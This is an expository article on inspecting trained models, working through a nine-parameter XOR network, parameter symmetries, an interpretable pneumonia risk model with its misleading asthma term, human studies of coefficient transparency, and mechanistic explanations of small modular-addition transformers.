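# Inspecting every weight and feature of a trained model, and where inspection becomes infeasible

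## What a trained model contains and what it means to inspect all of it

A trained machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. Designers choose the shape of the formula, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters over many rounds until the outputs fit a set of examples. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the model turns each new input into an output by plain arithmetic. Anyone with the parameter file can read every parameter and record every intermediate value the model computes.

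Testers often use black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and judge the model only by its outputs. But a model may give right answers on the test inputs for reasons that fail elsewhere, and testers can't tell this from the outputs. Inspecting the model's internals could help, though how much depends greatly on the model's size. A small clinical network may have a few hundred parameters and a language model has billions, so "inspecting all of it" means something different in the two cases. Several of the difficulties, however, don't depend on size and appear even in a network with nine parameters.

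### A network with nine parameters

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called its bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result for a particular input to the network is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe it as the simplest such function and perhaps the most widely used. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, which in simpler statistical models are usually called coefficients.

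The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units between input and output, and an output that is a weighted sum of the two activations:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Two weights lead into h1 and two into h2, and all four equal 1. The biases of h1 and h2 are 0 and −1. The weights from h1 and h2 to the output are 1 and −2, and the output has a bias of 0. The network therefore has nine parameters, including the two zero biases, which do not appear in the formulas but which training could have changed.

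With inputs restricted to zero and one there are only four cases to run.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR. The kind of unit they studied separates the possible inputs with one straight line, and no straight line puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two layers can compute it, and *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* credits the two-layer ReLU solution to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues.

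The list of parameters contains five ones, two zeros, a −1 and a −2. No single entry represents the rule "exactly one", which results from how the parts combine. h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 becomes active only when both are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) uses the formula for h2 alone as the standard way to build a logical AND from one ReLU unit.

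The word "feature" has two senses. An input feature is a measured quantity that goes into the model, such as x1 and x2 in this network, or a patient's age and drug dose in a medical one. A learned feature is a pattern that the model represents internally, such as "both inputs are on", which h2 represents. A learned feature need not correspond to a single unit. For example, neither h1 nor h2 alone represents "exactly one input is on", which appears only when the output layer computes h1 − 2h2. In large networks, learned features usually don't correspond to single units. These networks also store more learned features than they have units, which is called superposition.

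### What an open model lets a tester do

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. Some definitions are broader, such as the one in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which also includes the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. There are many levels of grey-box access between white-box and black-box, and an outside auditor may get any of them. Four operations matter most for a tester with full access, and they can be tried on the input (1,1).

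The simplest method is to record the activations, here h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Testers can do this for every unit over a whole test set and look for patterns. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system for doing this. A user writes a hypothesis as a small function, such as one that returns 1 on every character of a certain keyword and 0 elsewhere, and the system scores how closely each unit's activations follow it. A unit with a low score can still be important. Over the four inputs in the table, the correlation between h1 and the network's output is exactly zero, so a tester who used correlation to search for units that track "exactly one" would miss h1, even though the network gets three of the four cases wrong without it.

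A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input or parameter changes and everything else stays fixed. At (1,1) both units are active, and a small rise in x1 lowers the output by the same amount, because h1 contributes +1 and h2 contributes −2. At each of the other three inputs, one unit receives a sum of exactly zero, where the ReLU has a corner and the gradient does not exist. For example, raising x1 slightly from (1,0) lowers the output, and so does lowering it. Software still returns a number at these points by convention, but it would mislead a tester who relied on it about at least one direction.

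Ablation means switching off a part to see what changes. With h2 fixed at zero, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the last case, (1,1), is wrong. Even with full access to the network's internals, a tester who left out that input would conclude that h2 does nothing.

Finally, a tester can change a weight and run the inputs again. If the weight from h2 to the output goes from −2 to −1, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network now computes "at least one". The tester could have predicted that halving the correction would leave a remainder of one when both inputs are on. Because that prediction could have failed, the result is stronger evidence about what the −2 was for than looking at the weight alone.

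### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose a second tester receives another file, in which the weights into h1 are 10 and 10 instead of 1 and 1, and the weight from h1 to the output is 0.1 instead of 1. On (1,0) the unit's activation is now 10, the output layer multiplies it by 0.1, and the result is 1 as before. The two files give the same output for every input, tested or not, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so the 0.1 after the unit cancels the factor of 10 before it. The bias must be scaled too. The bias of h1 is zero, so it doesn't change, but the same scaling would change the bias of h2 from −1 to −10. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form, in which a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by α and its outgoing weights are divided by α.

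The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping h1 and h2, along with the weights attached to them, only changes the order of the two terms in the final sum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d units has d! such orderings, which is 2 for the example and about 2 × 10^13 for a layer of 16 units. Reordering works whatever function the units apply, but rescaling depends on the ReLU property and fails for smoother functions such as the sigmoid. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that some ReLU networks may allow other changes that preserve the function, although a non-negligible portion of parameter settings allows only these two.

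A weight's size therefore doesn't show how important it is. In the rescaled file, h1 has the largest incoming weights in the network, and its activation on (1,1) is 20, compared with 1 for h2. Ranking by size would put h1 far ahead in this file but not in the original, though both files describe the same function. Gradients with respect to the weights also change. On (1,1), the gradient for h1's outgoing weight rises from 2 to 20. Ablation avoids this problem because removing h1 has the same effect on the output in both files.

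It would be easy to regard this as a curiosity that careful people avoid, but it affects standard statistical tools. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, examine a common method for estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. The method needs a setting, the prior precision, which expresses how tightly one assumes the weights to cluster around zero, and it usually chooses that setting from the training data. Their smallest example is a single ReLU unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c. Multiply a by α, divide c by α, and the function stays put. The precision that the method selects is

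λ = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)) / 2, with q = (αa)² + (c/α)²,

where κ depends only on the data and the noise. With a, c and κ all equal to 1, λ comes to about 0.41 at α = 1 and about 0.01 at α = 10. One function thus receives two quite different settings, and with them different estimates of its uncertainty. Pal and Rai's general point is that a quantity which changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the particular weights that someone happened to store, and not of what the network learned. Their repair is to convert the network to a standard form first, with the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit in a chosen balance, and to measure afterwards.

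Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values can behave similarly but have very different parameters, and unit 7 in one has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that search for a matching order of units before comparing or merging two models. A tester who subtracts one model's parameters from the other's without this step may find large differences everywhere and learn nothing from them.

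### Exposing, attributing, explaining

People use "we looked inside the model" to describe three different achievements. Exposure means that all the numbers, both parameters and activations, are available. Attribution means finding out which of those numbers mattered for the output on one input. Explanation, the most demanding, means giving an account of the model good enough to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

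For the example network, exposure is the list of its nine numbers. Attribution depends on the input. On (1,0), ablation shows that h1 produces the whole output and h2 contributes nothing; on (1,1), both matter, and they cancel. Neither exposure nor attribution explains the network. The obvious candidate explanation, "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1", is true of all four tests but fails at (½, ½). There it either gives no answer or suggests 0, since neither input is 1, but the network outputs 1.

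A better account is that both units receive x1 and x2 with equal weights, so the output depends only on their sum. The output rises with the sum from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate, reaching 0 at a sum of 2 and going negative after that. For (0.3, 0.9), the sum is 1.2, so the output should be 0.8, and the arithmetic agrees (1.2 − 2 × 0.2). For (−5, 6), the sum is 1, so the output should be 1, which is not a correct answer to any sensible version of the question. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes the same defect. A two-unit ReLU network solves XOR by joining two separate regions of the input plane into one stripe, and this solution does not generalize beyond the bounds of the training data.

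The four tests cannot show this, because networks with quite different internal structures pass all of them. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) gives another solution with two ReLU units, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which computes the distance between the two inputs. Bates builds XOR in three layers from other logic gates, as "not both, and at least one".

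| input | sum network (the example) | distance network | Bates's gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four 0/1 cases | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Bates's version and the example use different steps but give the same output for every input whose sum is at most 2, and differ only above that. The distance network differs almost everywhere except at the corners. Training can produce such variety without a designer. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) trained two-unit ReLU networks on the four corners and found two different sets of weights that both fit XOR reasonably well.

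The example network was also unusually easy to explain because somebody designed it. Bates notes that he knows the purpose of every weight in his own constructions because he built them, not because he analysed them afterwards. With a trained network, the analyst has to work backwards from the weights to their purpose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show how badly that can go even when the whole network is visible.

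Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It has 25 parameters if every unit has a bias, so it is small enough to try every possibility. They first searched for circuits, which are sub-networks that still give the right answer on all the XOR data when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read the units as logic gates that were consistent with the recorded activations. They found 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where the activations behave as the algorithm requires, even under intervention. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 matching places in total. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network performs or where.

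When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five (from 15 parameters to 51, including biases), the median number of valid explanations found with the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues think these are undercounts, since they had to skip the denser circuits to keep the search manageable.

There is some reason for optimism, because these were toy networks on toy tasks, as Méloux and colleagues say, and networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer competing explanations, at least up to four gates. They also discuss the pragmatic view that a tester doesn't need the one true explanation, only one that predicts behaviour and the effects of interventions. This seems right for testing, but an explanation must then do more than fit the tests already run. Two explanations that fit the same recorded data can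 disagree about an input outside it, as the three networks in the table do at (3, 0), and the only way to tell which is better is to try such inputs.

### The arithmetic of scale

A person reading one parameter a second without pausing would finish the example in nine seconds and a network of 433 parameters in about seven minutes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would take about 48 years, and one with a trillion about 32,000 years. A machine that reads a billion parameters a second finishes a trillion in under 17 minutes, so reading time does not seriously limit exposure. The human reading times are often given as the reason large models can't be inspected, but they prove little because nobody needs to read the numbers by eye.

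Attribution is harder, but faster machines still help a good deal. Recording activations produces one value per unit for each test input. In 2018 Sellam and colleagues calculated that 128 units over a text of 6.2 million characters yield 3.1 gigabytes of activations, which was manageable then and is trivial now. Ablating units one at a time takes one run per unit and input. But when several units can do the same job, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the tester has to try combinations. Two units have four combinations of on and off, 16 have 65,536, and 128 have about 3 × 10^38, which would take some 10^22 years to test at a billion trials a second. Faster machines do not make an exhaustive search of that size feasible, so testers have to use shortcuts that can miss things.

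Explanation has a different bottleneck, which is finding hypotheses to test. Sellam and colleagues made their scoring of units against hypotheses up to 72 times faster than a plain implementation, but the user still had to supply the hypotheses. One of their test models completed database queries. It had 500 units in its main layer and was 80 per cent accurate on queries it was not trained on. They wanted to know whether it had memorised queries, relied on the last few characters or learned some of the grammar. Plots of four units over a short query showed one that seemed to dip at spaces and another that tended to activate inside certain words, but Sellam and colleagues called these observations guesses. They had access to every activation but lacked a statement to test, and a faster computer would only have produced the same plots sooner.

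## A pneumonia risk model whose every coefficient can be read

With some models, a tester doesn't have to search for a hypothesis, because they can read each part of the model as a claim and check it. The best-known medical example predicts deaths from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this model and the older project that had made such a model seem necessary.

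### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s that project tried several kinds of machine learning on pneumonia records to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, reached 0.77. On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

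The project went ahead with logistic regression anyway because of a rule found by a third method, which was less accurate than the neural network but produced readable rules. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the pattern to decide whom to send home would deprive patients with asthma of the care that had lowered their risk.

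The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule too, since the pattern was in the data, but nobody found the rule inside the network. They could have checked without inspecting the network's weights, by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for a few patients and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. They also knew how to fix the problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients. They decided against using the network because it might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend not admitting them. Switching the pregnancy input would reveal this, but only if somebody thought to test it.

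### Reading the model and editing it

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset. It holds 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and describes each by 46 input features, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model is a generalized additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

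score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f with one input is a curve, and each f with two inputs is a surface, which can be shown as a heat map. The training procedure selected the ten pairs from 1,035 possible ones. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms and where every curve is a straight line, so one coefficient describes each line. The score is in log odds, so the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

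A patient's score is therefore a sum that a reader can work out by hand. The average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores at least about −0.85, a risk of about 30 per cent or more.

*DNAMite* (2024) calls a model "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. Models with pair terms qualify only under certain conditions. The pneumonia model consists of 56 plots, and this did not make it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that it performed as well as the best 1990s neural networks on the same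 data.

A reader can find the asthma rule by going through the plots. The curves for single inputs share one vertical scale, where values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The asthma plot drops below zero for patients who have asthma. A doctor will see that this is backwards, and someone who knows the hospitals can work out why. Whoever edits the model can then delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so that removing one doesn't bias the rest of the prediction.

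The right new value is less obvious. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing such models and tries it on the same data. It removes the asthma effect but calls this a conservative edit, since one might argue that asthma should raise the risk. Testing on held-out patients can't settle the matter because the same hospitals treated them in the same way, so a correct edit will probably make the model look slightly worse. Justifying the edit requires knowing how patients were treated, and neither the parameters nor the test data contain that information.

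Reading the plots also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. The model assigns the same risk to heart rates of 40 and 120, which looked odd until they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Someone had entered both normal and missing rates as zero, so 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero. No data supports the curve between 40 and 120, and testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed this, because none of them has a recorded rate in that range either.

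Reading every plot is practical when there are 56. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 input features and more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients. A machine could do some of the reading. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 the plots of a pneumonia model one at a time and asked it to identify anything surprising. GPT-4 picked out the curve for creatinine, a substance that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Predicted risk falls once creatinine passes about 5.0 and again after about 10.4, although high levels usually mean worse health. GPT-4 also pointed out that the uncertainty there was wide, so the dip may be noise, and a person would still have to check.

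### When two inputs carry the same information

A readable coefficient can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. Caruana and colleagues warn that, because the inputs are correlated, adding or removing some and retraining would change the curves for the others. The problem is clearest when two inputs always agree.

Suppose that every patient with asthma in some dataset uses an inhaler and that no other patient does. Both inputs are 0 or 1. Three models fit equally well:

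| model | asthma coefficient | inhaler coefficient | effect on score: asthma and inhaler | the same after deleting the asthma term | effect on score: asthma, no inhaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

Any two coefficients that add up to −0.4 would give the same scores to patients like those in the data. (Rescaling the units of a ReLU network, by contrast, leaves the output the same for every possible input.) Model C is dangerous because its asthma coefficient is positive, as a doctor would expect. A reader who checks each coefficient against medical knowledge will approve it, though asthma patients still get a lower score than everyone else. Deleting the asthma term as a precaution would make model C worse by lowering their score further. The same deletion would fix model A and leave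 model B unchanged.

Inputs in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, so one split of the weight between them usually fits better than the others. The difference in fit may be small, and then a slightly different sample can shift the weight or flip its sign. A tester should examine correlated inputs together and also test the model on the case missing from the data, which here is a patient with asthma but no inhaler.

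The same effect can help repair the pneumonia model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term would likely show an increased risk. A record of intensive care would be a natural choice. Suppose asthma really adds 0.5 to the score, intensive care subtracts 1.5, and 90 per cent of asthma patients receive intensive care but only 10 per cent of others do. On average, asthma patients then score 0.5 − 1.35 = −0.85 and the others −0.15. Without an input for care, the model will give asthma a coefficient of roughly −0.7, the difference between these averages. Adding that input lets the model separate the two effects and recover a coefficient near +0.5.

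### What people do with the coefficients

All this assumes a careful reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested ordinary ones, in four randomized experiments with 3,800 participants from the online labour market Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs and some a model with eight, and within each group some saw the coefficients while others saw only the prediction. The two-input model was

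price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

All participants saw the same flats and, for the ordinary flats, the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour on the ordinary flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

The coefficients helped people understand the model. Those who saw the two-input version with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely, even though most people would have done better by copying them.

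The experiment ended by testing whether people could spot the model's errors on flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. Another flat, invented for the test, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted about $1.5 million. The table shows whether people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who did not.

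| experiment | participants | what was different | closer to the wrong prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimate before meeting the model | no difference |
| 4 | 800 | no guessing of the model's prediction; half saw a warning about unusual flats | yes without the warning, no difference with it |

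The effects are modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth, converted from the reported test statistics. The first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people moved from the prediction for the real two-bathroom flat. But the direction of the effects is the opposite of what most advocates of transparency would expect, and the team replicated it twice. The conference version (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) has the same conclusion.

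The researchers suggest information overload: people busy with the coefficients overlook what is odd about the flat. They also considered anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments had just guessed the model's prediction, and those who could see the coefficients guessed high. The effect remained when the fourth experiment removed that step, so anchoring on the guess can't fully explain it. Overload fits the result of the warning but is not proven. The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, and its two multipliers and one subtraction are little information to cause overload. Perhaps people find a price more justified when they can see how it was calculated.

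It is unclear how far this carries over to professional testers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied laypeople, one task and one type of model, and they say that experts might behave differently. They also say that their eight-input model may have confused people by giving a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which it did because that number is correlated with the number of bedrooms. Reading the coefficients did help the researchers themselves choose the trick flats, because it showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used the coefficients to decide what to test, whereas the participants had them on the screen while judging a single case. For people judging a single case, the third experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to write down one's own estimate before looking at the model.

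### Questions that stay hard

Even a patient reader with a fast computer can't answer every question about an additive model. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, work out which questions are hard in the technical sense: under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no algorithm answers them for every model in a time that grows only polynomially with the model's size. (Whole neural networks are hard to explain in this sense for most of the questions they consider.)

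One of the questions is which smallest set of a patient's inputs guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs might be. Suppose a hospital admits anyone with a score above zero. The constant is −0.5, and three inputs contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 for this patient, giving a score of 3. With other values, the lowest they could contribute is −1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first input's contribution could fall the furthest, so we hold it fixed and set the other two to their lowest. The score is then −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, still above zero, so the first input alone guarantees admission. Because the terms add up, ranking the inputs by how far each contribution could fall replaces a search through all combinations.

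The method needs the lowest and highest point of every curve. If each input has a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all. If the curves are splines, made of low-degree polynomials joined smoothly, it can calculate the extremes. But Bassan and colleagues prove that the question becomes hard if each curve is a neural network or a collection of boosted trees and its input can take any value in a range. The plot looks equally readable in either case. Sorting the inputs into bins first, as many of these models already do, makes the question easy again.

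Shapley values are a popular way to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. Each value is the average of what an input adds to the prediction, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. How hard the values are to compute depends on what counts as the output. They are easy to compute for the score of an additive model with binned inputs, and if the inputs are independent, each value is the height of that input's curve minus the curve's average. They are hard to compute for the yes-or-no decision that a hospital makes from the score, because the cut-off destroys the additivity. Rounding the coefficients coarsely helps, since the running total can then take only a limited number of values and a computer can keep count of them.

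When inputs are binned, it is also hard to find out whether an input can ever change the decision. An input whose curve is not flat changes the score, but it can change the decision only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the cut-off, and 40 yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations.

Bassan and colleagues consider only terms with a single input and leave interactions to future work. Their hardness results carry over to models with pair terms because those models include the simpler ones as a special case. Their results for the easy cases may not carry over, because with pair terms the lowest value of the sum can no longer be found by minimizing each term separately. The ten pairs in the pneumonia model are probably too few to make these cases hard, but using all 1,035 possible pairs could.

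## Tiny models trained on simple algorithms, and which of them have been fully explained

A reader can go through the pneumonia model one term at a time because its terms hardly mix. Each layer of a neural network mixes its inputs, and researchers have fully explained very few of these networks. To find out whether a full explanation is possible, they study small networks trained on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, because they know the right answers and can work out beforehand how a machine might compute them.

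### Addition by rotation

The best-known success is a network that adds modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out how it gets the other pairs right.

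The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, but with only one layer. It turns each number into a list of 128 values (its embedding), combines the two lists in a step called attention, and passes the result through 512 ReLU units. It then produces 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is its output. With these dimensions, the network has about 227,000 parameters.

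Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotation. Imagine a dial on which every number has an angle. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b ends at the angle for a + b, and passing a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The network uses five such dials. They differ in how far one step turns them, which is k/113 of a full turn, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If w is the angle of one step, each dial works as follows:

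1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the ReLU units combine these by two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is right.

Take 100 + 50 as an example. On the dial with k = 14, each step is 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 100 is at 140.2°, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640, and 50 is at 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives its sine, −0.504. The corresponding angle is 210.3°, which is the angle of 37 on this dial.

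So 37 scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° make almost exactly one full turn. The network separates the two by adding up all five dials:

| dial (k) | score for 37 | score for 45 | score for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The waves reinforce one another at the right answer, 37, and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, as here, the next-highest totals are at 53 and 21, each about half the total at 37. The trained network weights the dials somewhat unequally.

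The evidence comes largely from ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, a measure of error that rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also blocked the ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, through which the ReLU units pass their results to the logits. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

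The network works better when reduced to the explanation, which is reassuring but also means that the explanation describes a tidier network than the one training produced. The five waves account for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 ReLU units, 433 follow a simple formula in one frequency closely enough to meet the researchers' threshold. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, which seems fair, but they did not explain every part of the network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that there is still no full theoretical account of how transformers do modular addition.

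A computer can measure the network's accuracy by running all 12,769 pairs in a moment, but the explanation helped researchers understand training. The network fitted its training pairs early but did badly on the others until about round 10,000, when it improved suddenly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and saw the rotation method taking shape from about round 1,400, thousands of rounds before the test scores showed any progress.

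The work took a lot of manual effort and depended on looking for the right kind of wave. Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to involve every frequency, so researchers thought networks must use a messier method for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artifact of the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 17 modulo 113. Once the analyst orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents on dials, as in modular addition.

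### The clock and the pizza

Another network may add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many transformers to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock. It requires multiplying values from the two numbers, which attention makes possible because the weights it applies depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues held those weights constant, the network learned another method, which they call the Pizza.

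The Pizza method can be illustrated on a clock face by marking the two numbers being added and taking the point halfway between them. For 11 + 1, 10 + 2 and 8 + 4, which all make 12, this point lies on the vertical line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the point is on. This requires absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, as in the distance network for XOR.

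The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face, because their halfway point is always the centre. This is true of both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, though the sums differ. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. In one network, keeping a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy, while six circles gave 100 per cent.

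The Clock and Pizza methods both give perfect accuracy and arrange the embeddings in circles, so a tester who knew the 2023 result could easily mistake a Pizza network for a Clock. Checking the numerical fit might not reveal the mistake. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent, but a tester would have to think of that formula before comparing the two.

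Many networks used neither method. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34 per cent had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study. An explanation of one network that adds therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. The shares don't show how common each method is in general, because they depend on the mix of designs the researchers trained and on a strict threshold for counting an embedding as circular.

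### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to judge an explanation is by what it helps to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this test to small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but four numbers with 64 possible values each give 16.8 million inputs. If an analyst can show from the weights that attention always favours larger numbers, one check may cover many inputs.

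*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general way to turn an explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should prove a high minimum with a short computation. In experiments on models trained to find the largest of K numbers, more understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave minimums closer to the true accuracy.

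The main obstacle is that every explanation has small errors. Suppose an explanation has five steps, each off by up to 0.1. The errors will usually cancel in part, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they are all in the same direction and add up to 0.5. In a larger network, the guaranteed minimum can become too low to be useful. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases.

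### AlgZoo and its smallest models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is pursuing estimates of this kind. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The explained addition network is much larger, with 227,000 parameters, but much of it repeats one pattern at five frequencies, and ARC also has a stricter standard for an explanation.

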